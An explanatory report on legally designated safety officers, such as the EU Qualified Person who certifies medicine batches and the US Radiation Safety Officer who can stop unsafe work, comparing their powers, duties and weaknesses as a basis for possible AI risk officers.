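# Legally designated safety officers: personal duties, release authority and the case for AI risk officers

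## Four legally required safety roles and the powers each one carries

Before a factory in the European Union can sell a batch of medicine, a named individual called the Qualified Person must certify in a register that the batch complies with the law and with the medicine's marketing authorisation, which is the regulator's approval of that product. Article 51 of *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) sets this rule and requires the register to stay open to inspectors for at least five years. The Qualified Person can therefore block a batch by not signing, without having to issue an order or persuade anyone.

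The Qualified Person is a designated officer, meaning an employee or contractor whom the law requires an organisation to name and whose safety duties are set by law or regulation. The organisation chooses and pays this person, but it cannot write the core duties or remove them through an employment contract. The European Parliament and Council made the Qualified Person responsible "without prejudice to his relationship with" the manufacturer, and required the manufacturer to enable that person to do the job, for example by providing the necessary facilities.

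Other laws require designated officers for different dangers. US hospitals that use radioactive material must have a Radiation Safety Officer. US laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must have a Responsible Official, and UK banks and insurers must assign their main responsibilities to named senior managers. These roles carry different powers, so a law requiring an AI risk officer at the companies training the most capable AI models would have to choose which powers to give that officer.

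### How the roles began

The role of Qualified Person dates from 1975. European drug law had begun ten years earlier with a directive that followed the thalidomide scandal, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects. Member states still had different rules on manufacturing, and one state could repeat tests that another had already done. In the recitals of its *Second Council Directive 75/319/EEC* (1975), the Council of the European Communities said it wanted medicines to cross borders without repeated controls and, for safety, wanted someone with minimum qualifications to supervise their manufacture. The Qualified Person's signature serves both purposes. Under the current directive, a batch that moves from one member state to another with control reports signed by the Qualified Person is exempt from the same controls in the second state.

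National medicines regulators oversee the system. Member states had until November 1976 to adopt it, and Ireland's 1975 regulations already required the Qualified Person to check each batch. Martin, the manager of a pharmaceutical training centre, recalls in *Taking quality personally* (2006) that many of the UK's first Qualified Persons became eligible through work experience and that formal assessment began only in 1985.

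The Radiation Safety Officer runs the radiation protection programme of a hospital, clinic or other organisation that uses radioactive material. Congress created the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in 1974 because its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had been both promoting and regulating nuclear technology (Institute of Medicine, *Radiation in Medicine*, 1996). Many states regulate radioactive material themselves under agreements with the NRC. In a published rule, the NRC (2002) counted about 1,700 medical licensees of its own and about 4,200 institutions regulated by the 32 states that then had such agreements.

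The origin of this role is harder to date. The title was in use by June 1982, when the Advance Medical & Research Center (1982), a Michigan company, sent the NRC comments on proposed qualifications for Radiation Safety Officers. Clear authority in the medical rules came later, with an NRC revision that took effect in April 1987. *Revision of "Medical Use of Byproduct Material"* (Early, 1988) explained the change to nuclear medicine technologists. Before the revision, Early wrote, the officer's authority "was unclear", and it was difficult to act without strong support from the hospital's radiation committee. He cites no cases, so this is one insider's account. His account suggests that hospital officers were supposed to enforce the licence but could not count on being obeyed.

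The Responsible Official works at a laboratory or other entity that holds select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the US government lists as severe threats, such as Ebola viruses, the smallpox virus and botulinum neurotoxins. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs the select agent programme for human health, and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) runs it for agriculture. The role took its present form under the Bioterrorism Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the anthrax letters of 2001, and the regulations that followed in late 2002. Earlier federal rules had mostly governed the transfer of such agents between laboratories, so the government knew little about who possessed them. Under the new rules, every registered entity has one individual, vetted by the government, who answers to the agencies for the whole site.

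Unlike the other roles, most senior management roles in UK finance would exist without the law, since a bank would have a chief executive and a finance director anyway. The Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, gives these managers regulatory responsibilities and records them in a Statement of Responsibilities for each person. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) enforce it. According to the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), detailed statutory requirements seemed necessary when confidence in financial regulation was low after the financial crisis. The government now considers some of them a burden without much benefit. It plans to move the detailed rules on Statements of Responsibilities from statute into the regulators' rulebooks, which requires new legislation.

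### Four powers that are easy to confuse

Release authority is the power to decide whether something may leave the organisation, so that nothing leaves without the officer's certification. Of the four officers, only the Qualified Person has it in the strict sense. A batch stays blocked until the Qualified Person signs, even if the reason for the delay is illness, doubt or a pending laboratory result. The power is narrow, since the certificate covers only compliance with the law and with the marketing authorisation, not the broader merits of the medicine.

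The Radiation Safety Officer has stop authority, the power to halt work already under way. Under the NRC's *Authority and responsibilities for the radiation protection program*, the licensee (the organisation that holds the licence) must give the officer "sufficient authority, organizational freedom, time, resources, and management prerogative" to stop unsafe operations. Work continues by default if the officer is away or has not been told about a problem. The officer therefore needs information quickly and must be willing to interrupt colleagues who would rather continue, some of them senior physicians. The same rule gives the hospital's management, rather than the officer, control over who may start. Management must approve each authorised physician, pharmacist and medical physicist in writing before that person begins work.

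A hospital's radiation licence belongs to the institution, not to its Radiation Safety Officer, and the regulator pursues the institution. The NRC's *Demand for Information* to a veterans' hospital in Chillicothe, Ohio, an enforcement document from the 1990s, names the medical center as the licence holder and sets out what the licence allows it to do. If the officer resigns in protest, the hospital keeps the licence but has to find a replacement. In the meantime, the current rule lets it use a qualified temporary officer for up to 60 days a year.

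The Responsible Official's characteristic power is to act for the institution. The regulation, in the version that FindLaw publishes, requires this person to have "authority and responsibility to act on behalf of the entity". Much of this power concerns dealings with the government. For example, when a laboratory identifies Ebola virus in a diagnostic specimen, the Responsible Official must report it immediately and then submit a form within seven calendar days. Duties inside the institution include making sure that annual inspections take place and that any deficiencies found are corrected. But the regulation does not explicitly list the official's internal powers, as the NRC's does, and routine experiments do not need the official's signature. How much the official can do in a dispute with a well-funded researcher depends on how far the institution honours the general requirement of authority.

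Assigned responsibility is different again, and is only loosely a power. A UK senior manager can usually stop a project or refuse to launch a product, but that ability comes from being an executive. The Senior Managers Regime adds a Duty of Responsibility, under which a regulator can sanction a senior manager for the firm's breach in their area if they did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regime relies on the manager considering that risk beforehand. It does not require a senior manager to certify that a particular decision is safe, so a firm can do something reckless without that certification.

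The Qualified Person has release authority and is personally answerable for using it. Pharmaceutical Technology's *The Role of the Qualified Person in European Pharmaceutical Regulations* (2010) describes personal responsibility and liability as the main difference between European and US drug manufacturing rules. One of its two writers chaired the advisory board of the European association for Qualified Persons, so he had some interest in stressing the role's importance, but an earlier version of the European Commission's *Annex 16*, the guidance on batch release, also supports the point. One of its stated aims was to make the Qualified Person who certified a batch easy to identify if a defect or recall followed. A legislature could separate release authority from personal liability by making an executive liable without giving them a veto, as the UK did, or by giving someone a veto with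 no personal penalty for misusing it.

Appointment also differs by role. Some regulators vet the individual directly, while the NRC does so through the institution's licence. The NRC's *Medical Use of Byproduct Material* lists the Radiation Safety Officer's training and experience among the contents of a licence application. The last column of the table is the most simplified. The NRC can act against individuals who deliberately break its rules, and US law allows fines against both people and institutions for select agent violations, but in both systems the institution is the usual target.

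| Role | Legal source | Main power | Who approves the person | Who is punished |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qualified Person | Directive 2001/83/EC, Articles 48–52 | Certifying each batch for release | National medicines regulator | Qualified Person and manufacturer |
| Radiation Safety Officer | US federal rule 10 CFR 35.24 | Stopping unsafe work | Management, with regulator's review through the licence | Usually the licensee |
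| Responsible Official | US federal rule 42 CFR 73.9 and its agricultural counterparts | Acting for the entity | Federal health or agriculture officials, after a security check | Usually the entity |
| Senior manager | UK Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 | Carrying assigned responsibility | FCA or PRA | Senior manager and firm |

The UK entry under approval may change. A firm now needs a regulator's consent before it appoints any senior manager. For some posts, the UK government intends to let regulators accept a notification instead, once the firm has assessed the candidate itself. A minority of respondents to its consultation worried about this, and some thought that internal pressure, for example from a group's headquarters, could lead to unsuitable appointments.

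### Inspectors, committees and ordinary safety managers

An outside inspector also enforces safety law but works for the state. Inspectors from a national medicines regulator can enter a European drug factory at any time, and the company does not decide their pay or promotion. But they know less about the factory, because they see only the day of the visit and what the records show, while a Qualified Person has to judge every batch. Designated officers are a compromise, because they know the organisation from inside but depend on it for their living.

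A safety committee spreads the work over several people. The NRC requires one at hospitals with two or more of certain types of radioactive treatment or device. Its members include representatives of management and the nursing service, the Radiation Safety Officer, and a physician or other authorised user for each type of use. The committee oversees the work, and the officer is supposed to act between meetings. Early shows that a vague division between the two can cause problems, since before 1987 an officer without the committee's support could do little.

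In July 2026, the NRC proposed focusing the committee requirements on higher-risk treatments and letting hospitals rely on a temporary Radiation Safety Officer for longer (*Reducing Barriers to Medical Use Licensing*). The final rule is planned for 31 March 2027, according to a timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a US think tank.

US drug rules require a quality control unit, a department that is closer to a legally designated safety officer. Pharmaceutical Technology compares its responsibilities with those of the heads of manufacturing and quality control in a European factory. The unit can reject a bad batch, but the US rules don't designate an individual to certify each batch and answer personally for the certificate.

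Many safety managers hold posts that no law requires. Such a manager may be better qualified than a designated officer and may have more influence in practice, particularly with a sympathetic chief executive. But the employer can narrow the manager's duties, move the post down the hierarchy or abolish it, often without telling anyone outside the organization. A European drug manufacturer, by contrast, must have a Qualified Person permanently and continuously at its disposal, and must inform the regulator immediately if it replaces that person unexpectedly.

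## Certifying each batch before sale: the Qualified Person in medicines

A company needs a manufacturing authorisation to make medicines in the EU. Under Article 41 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001), an applicant must have the services of at least one Qualified Person, as well as suitable premises and equipment. Article 48 extends that duty for as long as the company holds the authorisation. A company whose only Qualified Person leaves therefore no longer meets the conditions of its authorisation and has nobody to certify the next batch.

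Under Article 49, a Qualified Person needs a university degree, normally at least four years long, in pharmacy, medicine, veterinary medicine, chemistry, pharmaceutical chemistry and technology, or biology. The course must cover twelve basic subjects, including analytical chemistry, microbiology and toxicology, and a candidate whose degree omitted any of these must show the national regulator adequate knowledge of them. The candidate needs at least two years of practical experience with authorised manufacturers, analysing medicines and testing their quality. A five-year degree can cut that to one year, and a six-year degree to six months.

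Under the formal requirements, then, someone with two years' experience of testing tablets could qualify to certify vaccines. The European Commission partly addresses this in Annex 16, its guidance on batch release. Qualified Persons must know in detail the steps they take responsibility for, and must be able to prove continuous training in the type of product and how the factory makes it.

Countries have also created rather different professions under the same article. In 2010 Pharmaceutical Technology described a British system in which professional bodies for biologists, pharmacists and chemists trained candidates and assessed their eligibility. France required a pharmacist with a seat on the company's board. That pharmacist was more senior than the British equivalent but had less contact with the batches, because he or she delegated the actual work within the quality organisation.

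### The 2026 reform keeps the role

The EU has adopted a replacement for the directive, but most of it does not apply yet. The Council adopted its position on 28 September 2026 and the Parliament approved the texts on 25 November, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff's briefing *EU Pharma Package Approved* (2026). *EU's new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026), from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, gives 23 December 2026 as the date of entry into force. Most provisions will apply only from December 2028, according to the Spanish news agency Europa Press's *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica, que se aplicará en su mayoría* (2026). Member states also have to write the new directive into national law. Until then the existing rules continue to apply, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU Pharma Package* (2026).

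The EU's pharmaceutical reform renumbers the articles on the Qualified Person but changes little in them. In the final compromise text of February 2026, the Council of the European Union kept the duty to have a Qualified Person, the certification of every batch, and the register. Arthur Cox describes the adopted texts as carrying forward the institutions' agreed framework, so they very probably include these provisions. The qualification conditions move into an annex, and a trade news report, *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation*, found no "real relief" there.

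The compromise text adds that the Qualified Person must live and work in the EU, and that both that person and the company must make sure the person's experience suits the products. The largest change concerns decentralised manufacturing, in which registered sites carry out some production or testing without a manufacturing authorisation of their own. The central site's Qualified Person must audit those sites regularly, visit them periodically, and warn regulators without undue delay about anything that affects the quality or safety of the medicines. These duties require more first-hand knowledge than the existing guidance, under which a Qualified Person can rely on somebody else's audit. The company must match its resources to the number of sites and give the Qualified Person access to their premises, electronic systems and documents.

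### From finished batch to signed certificate

The directive specifies what the Qualified Person certifies, but most of the method is in Annex 16. The European Commission revised that guidance in 2015, effective April 2016, partly because supply chains had become global and partly because member states had interpreted the older text differently.

The certificate confirms that the batch meets the product's marketing authorisation, including its approved sites, processes and test limits, and complies with good manufacturing practice, the EU's standard for running a drug factory. Staff check how the factory made and tested the batch, and then the Qualified Person certifies it. The company moves the batch into saleable stock only after certification. The certifying Qualified Person must belong to a manufacturer or importer named in the marketing authorisation.

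Paragraph 1.6 of Annex 16 requires the Qualified Person to ensure only three things personally: that the company's manufacturing authorisation permits the certification, that any extra duties under national law are complete, and that the certification is entered in the register. None of these is a check on the medicine itself, and Annex 16 does not require the Qualified Person to examine it.

The main requirements are in paragraph 1.7, which lists 21 matters. The Qualified Person is responsible for ensuring that all of them are in order, but may delegate the tasks to trained staff or third parties.

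| Subject | Matters on the list | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supply chain and materials | 6 | A document showing the entire supply chain; active ingredients made to the required standard |
| Sites, audits and agreements | 4 | Audit reports available to the Qualified Person; technical agreements in place |
| Making and testing the batch | 5 | Complete records; test results within the approved specification |
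| Changes and problems | 4 | Investigations far enough along to support certification; no complaint or recall that rules it out |
| Packaging and shipping | 2 | Safety features on the pack; suitable arrangements for distribution |

With so much delegated, a Qualified Person mostly certifies other people's work. The Commission accepts this, but asks for "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded". Annex 16 gives its most detailed requirements for audits by outside parties. The audit report must describe in detail each area the auditors examined. Someone must then assess and approve the report in writing, and the Qualified Person must have access to the documents behind it. If an audit result could critically affect a product's quality, the Qualified Person should know about it before certifying the batches concerned. Audits must also be repeated, at intervals that depend on the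 risk rather than on a fixed number of years.

Each batch of medicine imported from outside the EU must also undergo a full analysis in a member state, including measurement of at least all its active substances, unless the EU has a suitable agreement with the exporting country. The importer may take the samples at the foreign factory, but it must first audit the sampling and show by a comparative study that the samples represent what arrives. To justify continuing to sample there, it must also randomly test some samples taken after importation.

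In the EU, every manufacturing site must have a Qualified Person. If a site does only part of the work, its Qualified Person signs a confirmation for that part and takes responsibility for it. The Qualified Person who certifies the finished batch can either accept responsibility for everything or share it with those who signed confirmations. To share it, all parties must formally agree a document specifying who judges the effect of any deviation (a departure from the approved process or from good manufacturing practice). Without this document, Qualified Persons at different sites might each assume that the other had dealt with the problem.

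### A batch from two sites, with one deviation

In an invented example, a company makes paracetamol tablets at a plant in Ireland and packs them in Belgium, where the Qualified Person certifies the finished batch. While the Irish plant is drying the powder for one batch, the temperature stays six degrees above the approved maximum for 25 minutes. Staff notice the alarm, record the event and finish the batch.

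The file that reaches the Belgian Qualified Person would contain, at least:

- a signed confirmation from the Irish Qualified Person, identifying the batch, the manufacturing stages and the agreement between the sites
- the production and packing records, with the temperature log
- the investigation of the overheating, its cause and the repair
- test results for the finished tablets, beside the limits in the marketing authorisation
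- an assessment of the risk to patients, from whoever the agreement makes responsible for it

Annex 16 allows the Qualified Person to certify a batch after a deviation only if the materials and the finished tablets meet their registered specifications. The Qualified Person therefore has to know whether they do before any discussion of risk. If the tablets dissolve too slowly to pass, no risk assessment can allow the batch to be certified by this route.

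If the tablets pass, the reason for the overheating matters. If engineers trace it to a broken sensor, replace the sensor, and find normal temperatures in the records of earlier batches, then the event was unexpected and the company has corrected its cause. If they never find the cause, the company cannot have corrected it. If the logs show the same overheating in the previous four batches, the fifth occurrence is hard to call unexpected. The company would then have to repair the dryer properly or ask the regulator to vary the marketing authorisation, and it would also have to review the earlier batches again.

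Finally, the Qualified Person judges whether the effect on quality, safety and efficacy is negligible. Extra heat might break down some of the active ingredient, so they would look closely at the tests for breakdown products. They would also consider whether to put the batch into the company's stability programme, which tests stored samples over time, in case damage appears later. A biological medicine would call for more caution, since the Commission warns that deviations can affect such products in unexpected ways.

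Given the broken sensor and good test results, the Belgian Qualified Person could reasonably certify the batch. The model certificate in Annex 16 has a fixed statement that all stages fully complied with good manufacturing practice and the marketing authorisation, and no field for deviations. The overheating would stay in the company's records, where an inspector could find it, but someone who saw only the certificate would not know about it.

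Annex 16 has no procedure for when a Qualified Person refuses to certify a batch. The batch stays in quarantine at the site or moves under quarantine to another approved one, and locked doors, labels or computer controls keep it out of saleable stock. The company can investigate further, run more tests or destroy the batch. It can also ask another of its Qualified Persons to certify it, because Annex 16 does not forbid seeking a second signature. Annex 16 also imposes no general duty to record the reasons for a refusal or report it to the regulator. The second person has some reason to be cautious, because they would be signing in their own name with the same deviation report in the file.

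### Why the company cannot easily overrule a refusal

The Qualified Person's power comes mostly from the rule that a batch may not be sold until it is certified. A manager who wanted to sell an uncertified batch would plainly have to break the law, and the missing entry in the register would be evidence of it. Any delay also costs the company money, which gives it a strong reason to supply any evidence the Qualified Person still needs.

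It also helps that the regulator and the company set the test limits in the marketing authorisation before the batch was made, when nobody knew which batch would fail or how much money would depend on it. The Qualified Person only has to show that the result for the slow-dissolving tablets is outside the limit, not that the tablets are dangerous. The sales director cannot bargain over the limit, because the Qualified Person has no power to change it.

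A batch can meet every line of its written specification and still contain a contaminant that nobody thought to test for. The rule on deviations also allows some judgement. People can argue about whether an effect is "negligible" in a way that they cannot argue about a failed test, so a determined manager would probably push on this point.

The Qualified Person also makes this decision often. A plant that makes 200 batches a year needs 200 signatures, and most refusals put only one batch at risk, which a company can usually survive. A Qualified Person whose only decision was whether the company could sell its main product at all would face far more pressure and have no routine to rely on. But repetition may make people careless, since someone who has read 199 clean files will probably read the next one faster. Of these features, the default that an unsigned batch cannot be sold would be the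 worst to lose. Without it, the Qualified Person would be a well-informed adviser whom the company could ignore, even with a clear specification and frequent decisions.

### The American alternative

In the United States, the company's quality control unit, rather than a Qualified Person, approves or rejects drugs. The two systems are otherwise similar. Pharmaceutical Technology cites a working group at the US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration, that found many more similarities than differences between the various manufacturing rules.

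An American company can choose which member of its quality unit signs, and can replace that person as it would any other employee. A European company must use a Qualified Person whom the national regulator has registered or approved, and only another registered Qualified Person can take over the certification itself.

An American factory can sell its medicines in the US once its quality unit approves them, but those it exports to Europe also need certification by the importer's Qualified Person.

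None of this shows that requiring a named person makes medicines safer. Pharmaceutical Technology gives no defect or recall figures comparing the two systems, and the United States supplies a very large market without the role. A quality unit with real authority may catch the same faulty batches. The European system should make more difference where the quality department has little power within its company, because the department's head cannot quietly let a batch through on a colleague's instructions without someone putting their name to it.

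### Where certification breaks down

A Qualified Person can only be as well informed as the file, and inspectors often find fault with the work that produces the file. Unger, in *The 10 Most-Cited MHRA GMP Inspection Deficiencies By Annex/Chapter*, broke down the problems that UK medicines inspectors recorded in 2018, when the UK was still in the EU. These are some of the requirements that companies failed to meet:

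| Requirement | Deficiencies in 2018 |
| --- | --- |
| Adequate analysis of the root causes of deviations and defects | 245 |
| Full recording, investigation and correction of significant deviations | 156 |
| Traceable records, made at the time of each action | 141 |
| Documented selection and approval of suppliers of starting materials | 50 |
| Proper approval and maintenance of suppliers of active substances | 48 |
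| A written contract for outsourced work | 47 |
| A contract that makes clear who does each step | 43 |
| Quarantine of incoming materials and finished products until release | 17 |

The two largest numbers concern investigations, and together they made up 29 percent of all deficiencies under the guide's chapter on quality systems. This is a problem for the rule on deviations, which relies on sound investigations. In the paracetamol case, the Belgian Qualified Person's decision depended on the Irish engineers having found the true cause. If they had wrongly blamed a sensor because it was easy to replace, the file would have looked just as good.

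The 2018 counts indicate that inspectors regularly find weaknesses in the systems on which a Qualified Person relies, but they do not show how often Qualified Persons make mistakes. Unger reports no rates per inspection or per batch, and she does not analyse Annex 16. A deficiency in a supplier's paperwork may never have affected a medicine that anyone took. The regulator, MHRA, published an earlier set of such data, for 2015, so that companies could check themselves against the findings, not to measure whether batch certification works.

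Qualified Persons have to rely more on others when supply chains are long. The requirement for a Qualified Person at each manufacturing site applies only within the EU, so an importer may have no signed confirmation from a counterpart at the foreign factory. The importer's Qualified Person relies instead on audit reports, test results and a diagram of the supply chain, which should include subcontractors for critical steps such as sterilising components. If several imported batches come from the same bulk product, the Qualified Person may rely on tests of the first batch, provided that the company has justified this and checked the storage, transport and identity of the rest. Each of these shortcuts is sensible, but together they mean that the Qualified Person may be making a decision about a factory they have never visited.

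Someone who reads a batch record a week later cannot tell whether the operator wrote down the temperature at the time or filled in a plausible number at the end of the shift. The 141 deficiencies on timely and traceable records suggest that this problem is common, though Unger's tables do not distinguish late entries from false ones.

Some companies use contract Qualified Persons, who are independent professionals rather than employees. Pharmaceutical Technology explains that they have the same duties as employed Qualified Persons, need the same registration or approval, and should have a detailed agreement with the company. A contractor with several clients might find it easier to refuse to certify a batch for one of them. But a contractor who comes in only to review files will know less about how the factory runs day to day, and a company that dislikes a refusal may not renew the contract.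 The company would have to notify the regulator of the change, but could describe it as routine. The inspection counts on outsourcing contracts don't show which effect is stronger, because they cover outsourced work in general.

Evidence on commercial pressure is weaker still, because Unger's tables have no category for managers who pressured somebody to sign. The rules do make such pressure possible. According to Pharmaceutical Technology, companies can choose whom the Qualified Person reports to, and may even appoint the head of manufacturing if that person has the qualifications. Under Article 48 of the directive, an owner who personally holds the manufacturing authorisation can also certify the firm's batches. In both cases, the person who decides whether a batch is fit for sale has a direct interest in selling it. National authorities can suspend a Qualified Person who neglects the job,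 but only if they find out about the neglect.

Regulators may hear about a refusal only if it has consequences outside the factory. Under a provision of the EU guide that Unger reproduces, manufacturers should report a quality defect that could lead to a recall or an abnormal restriction in supply, so a refused batch that leaves pharmacies short of a medicine should come to the regulator's attention. But if a more accommodating colleague signs for the batch the following week, the regulator may never learn that anyone refused.

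## Stopping unsafe work: the Radiation Safety Officer

If a Radiation Safety Officer does nothing, the work continues, whereas a batch can't be sold until a Qualified Person releases it. The US rule for medical uses of radioactive material, 10 CFR 35.24, therefore has to ensure that someone has accepted the job and has the means to intervene.

Under the NRC's rule, the hospital's management appoints the officer, who agrees in writing to be responsible for implementing the radiation protection programme. Management must also put the officer's authority and duties in writing. It must give the officer the power to stop unsafe operations, and enough authority, time and resources to identify safety problems, initiate or recommend corrections, and verify that staff have made them. Without that verification, a department could promise a repair and restart work without making it.

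The officer may delegate tasks to an Associate Radiation Safety Officer, but not the authority or responsibility for the programme. The hospital can break the rule before any accident happens, because management must give the officer enough time and access to the treatment rooms. An inspector might find this breach hard to prove. Carey, Buckley and colleagues (2010) noted in *Radiation Safety Officer Qualifications for Medical Facilities*, a report for the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, that the regulations set no minimum hours. The NRC's main guidance called only for the officer to be on site periodically.

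### Training and replacement

A separate rule, 10 CFR 35.50, sets several routes into the job. These are the main ones, in the version that FindLaw publishes:

| Route | Main requirements |
| --- | --- |
| Certification in health physics, the profession of radiation protection | A science or engineering degree, normally five years' experience, and an examination |
| Certification in medical physics | A master's degree or doctorate, two years' practical training or supervised experience, and an examination |
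| Structured training | 200 hours of classroom and laboratory work, a year's full-time experience under a Radiation Safety Officer, and a signed attestation of competence |
| Existing authorisation on a licence | Status as an authorised physician, pharmacist or medical physicist, with experience of the safety of similar uses |

Every candidate also needs training in radiation safety, regulatory issues and emergency procedures for the hospital's own types of use. For the structured route, according to Carey and colleagues, regulators usually rely on the experienced officer who signs the attestation rather than judging the quality of the teaching themselves.

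The last route lets a physician who uses radioactive material also serve as the officer. That may be sensible in a small diagnostic clinic, where Carey and colleagues thought requiring an officer at all seemed "somewhat excessive". But then nobody independent has the authority to stop that physician's work.

When an officer leaves permanently, the hospital must notify its regulator in writing within 30 days. A permanent successor cannot start until the regulator has amended the licence, but a qualified temporary officer can start without prior approval if the hospital notifies the regulator within 30 days. Carey and colleagues mention no duty to explain why an officer left, so a resignation over an ignored stop order could look like any other change of staff.

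### The officer, the committee and the executives

In guidance for hospitals, the NRC describes a "management triangle" of executive management, the Radiation Safety Officer and the radiation safety committee. It calls the three equally important, but holds executive management ultimately responsible because the institution has the licence. Executive management means someone at the level of chief executive or senior vice-president, not the head of radiology or nuclear medicine, however large the department.

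Authorised physicians, rather than the officer, usually supervise the technologists who handle the material, though they do so under the officer's oversight. The committee brings these people together. Its management representative cannot be an authorised user or the officer, so at least one member should be able to commit the hospital's money without having a treatment programme to defend. Carey and colleagues said the committee must keep written minutes and meet at least twice a year, and they recommended quarterly meetings.

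### The 2026 proposals leave the stop authority alone

The NRC is rewriting many of its rules under a presidential order of May 2025. Its July 2026 proposal for medical uses would let a temporary officer serve 120 days a year instead of 60, because hospitals, particularly rural ones, often cannot recruit a permanent officer in time. It would require a committee only where a hospital has two or more types of use or unit that need a written directive, a physician's signed order for a particular treatment. The committee would no longer need a nursing representative. In explaining its changes to section 35.24, the NRC mentions no change to the officer's power to stop unsafe operations.

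The existing rule applies until the final one takes effect. The final rule is planned for March 2027, after the presidential order's deadline of 23 November 2026, according to *NRC Proposed Rule Eases Regulatory Burden on Radiopharmaceutical Licensees*, a briefing by the law firm McGuireWoods.

Other proposals could still affect how the officer works. One would let hospitals approve new physicians for diagnostic uses without a licence amendment, which would make the hospitals' own checks more important. The NRC also plans to reconsider the principle that radiation doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are already within the legal limits. If it dropped the principle, an officer would have a weaker argument for stopping work that stayed within the limits but exposed people to more radiation than necessary. Most of the proposed changes to radiation protection are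 in the general rules that apply to all categories of licensee, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

### A senior physician objects to a stop order

Suppose a hospital treats thyroid cancer with liquid radioactive iodine. On Monday, the Radiation Safety Officer finds contamination in the corridor outside the treatment room. A scan shows that a technologist has taken in some iodine, though less than the legal limit. The officer closes the room until staff have found the leak and cleaned up. The senior physician objects because a patient who has spent weeks preparing is due for treatment on Tuesday.

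The officer can stop the work without the physician's consent or a committee vote, because management has already given the officer authority to stop unsafe work. The technologists may still hesitate, since their supervisor is the physician, not the officer. A sensible officer would tell them directly to stop, put a notice on the door and call the executive responsible for radiation safety before the physician does.

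The physician might ask the head of radiology to reopen the room, who may be powerful in the hospital but is not executive management in the NRC's sense. The physician could also ask for a committee meeting, and might well be a member as the authorised user for iodine treatment. Section 35.24 gives the committee oversight but no procedure for appeals, so the hospital's own policy would have to settle whether a majority could lift the order.

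The chief executive could overrule the officer in practice, and nothing in section 35.24 expressly forbids it. But if the room is unsafe, the hospital risks one violation for the unsafe work and another for failing to give the officer enough authority to stop it. If the officer has misread the survey, reopening the room may be lawful. The rule does not define "unsafe", so the officer will have a stronger case with a reading above a limit in the hospital's written procedures than with a general worry. The executive might also find a clean room elsewhere for Tuesday's patient, which would answer the physician's objection without lifting the order.

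Section 35.24 requires the hospital to keep records of the officer's appointment and authority and of certain management approvals, but not of the stop order, the objection or the decision to overrule. If resolving the dispute changes the radiation protection programme, management must approve the change in writing and the hospital must keep that approval. If it doesn't, the only record of the dispute might be in committee minutes or the officer's own notes. The officer should write down the readings, the time of the order and the name of anyone who reversed it.

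The regulator would not automatically hear about any of this. The hospital must report a technologist's dose above the legal limit, and it must telephone the regulator about a medical event (broadly, a serious departure from the prescribed treatment) by the day after discovering it. Neither has happened in this example, so the regulator would probably learn of the dispute at its next inspection or if someone contacted it directly. Federal law protects employees who contact the regulator, although an officer may still worry about the next contract.

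### Universities and industry

Section 35.24 covers medical use, so a university laboratory that labels proteins with radioactive phosphorus comes under other rules. A large university often has a licence of broad scope, under which its radiation safety committee approves researchers and their projects. The officer usually deals with a principal investigator, the senior scientist who runs the laboratory, rather than a physician. The officer's power to stop an experiment comes mainly from the licence conditions and the university's policies. The committee can usually suspend a researcher's permission to use radioactive material.

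Delay also has different consequences in a laboratory. A principal investigator may lose an experiment or a publication, whereas a physician can point to a patient who needs treatment. Stopping research should therefore be easier to justify, but the officer may have to watch dozens of laboratories where students do most of the handling of radioactive material.

The NRC's rule for industrial radiography, which uses radiation to look for flaws in welds and other metal parts, makes the officer responsible for stopping unsafe work. Hospital officers have the authority to stop unsafe work, but section 35.24 does not state it as a duty in the same way. Industrial officers are often closer to the operation, and some also run or maintain the equipment. Those officers know the machine well but may be judging their own repairs.

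### Persuasion backed by the power to stop

How often hospital officers use their stop authority is hard to count, because section 35.24 does not require hospitals to record or report it. Most disagreements probably end before that point, because when an officer asks a physician to change a procedure, both know the officer could close the room if the physician refuses.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described a similar relationship between regulators and companies in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). In their enforcement pyramid, regulators begin with persuasion and, if a company keeps resisting, move up through warnings and penalties to suspending or revoking its licence. Most of the work is persuasion, but it depends on the regulator's power to impose sanctions. Companies can ignore a regulator that has no sanctions, and people have a reason to hide mistakes if the regulator punishes every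 one.

Inside a hospital, the officer might begin with a conversation, then send a written warning, take the matter to the committee, and finally stop the work. The regulator's power over the licence backs each step. The comparison is imperfect because stopping work is a way to prevent harm as well as a sanction. A cooperative technologist who has just spilled iodine needs to stop at once, and going through a series of warnings first would make no sense.

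Early's account of hospital officers struggling without clear authority before 1987 suggests that persuasion alone was often not enough, which supports part of the theory. But he did not measure whether hospitals became safer afterwards.

A study of a university suggests that formal authority is not enough either. In *To Hive or to Hold?* (2015), the sociologist Ruthanne Huising compared health physicists, who handled radiation safety, with biosafety officers. Both groups had formal authority over laboratories, but researchers deferred more readily to the health physicists. Huising attributed this to the menial work the health physicists still did in the laboratories, which gave them regular contact with researchers and detailed knowledge of how they worked. The biosafety officers had passed much of their menial work to others.

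The health physicists seem to have gained influence by being useful and present, which would explain that difference better than stronger sanctions would. Being present also put them where they could notice problems. This evidence comes from one university and may not apply elsewhere, but an officer who visits only to enforce rules would probably hear less and have a harder time persuading people.

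### Philadelphia: six years of faulty implants

The Veterans Affairs hospital in Philadelphia treated prostate cancer by implanting small radioactive seeds, and between 2002 and 2008 most of these treatments went wrong. The Department of Veterans Affairs eventually reported 97 of 116 as medical events. Some patients received too little radiation in the prostate, and others received too much in nearby organs. In March 2010, the NRC proposed a fine of $227,500.

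An early sign of trouble came in 2003, when many of one patient's seeds ended up in his bladder. The physician rewrote the treatment plan to fit the seeds that remained in the prostate, and the case did not count as a medical event. Later, a computer fault prevented staff from calculating the doses that patients had actually received, and the implants continued for about a year without those calculations.

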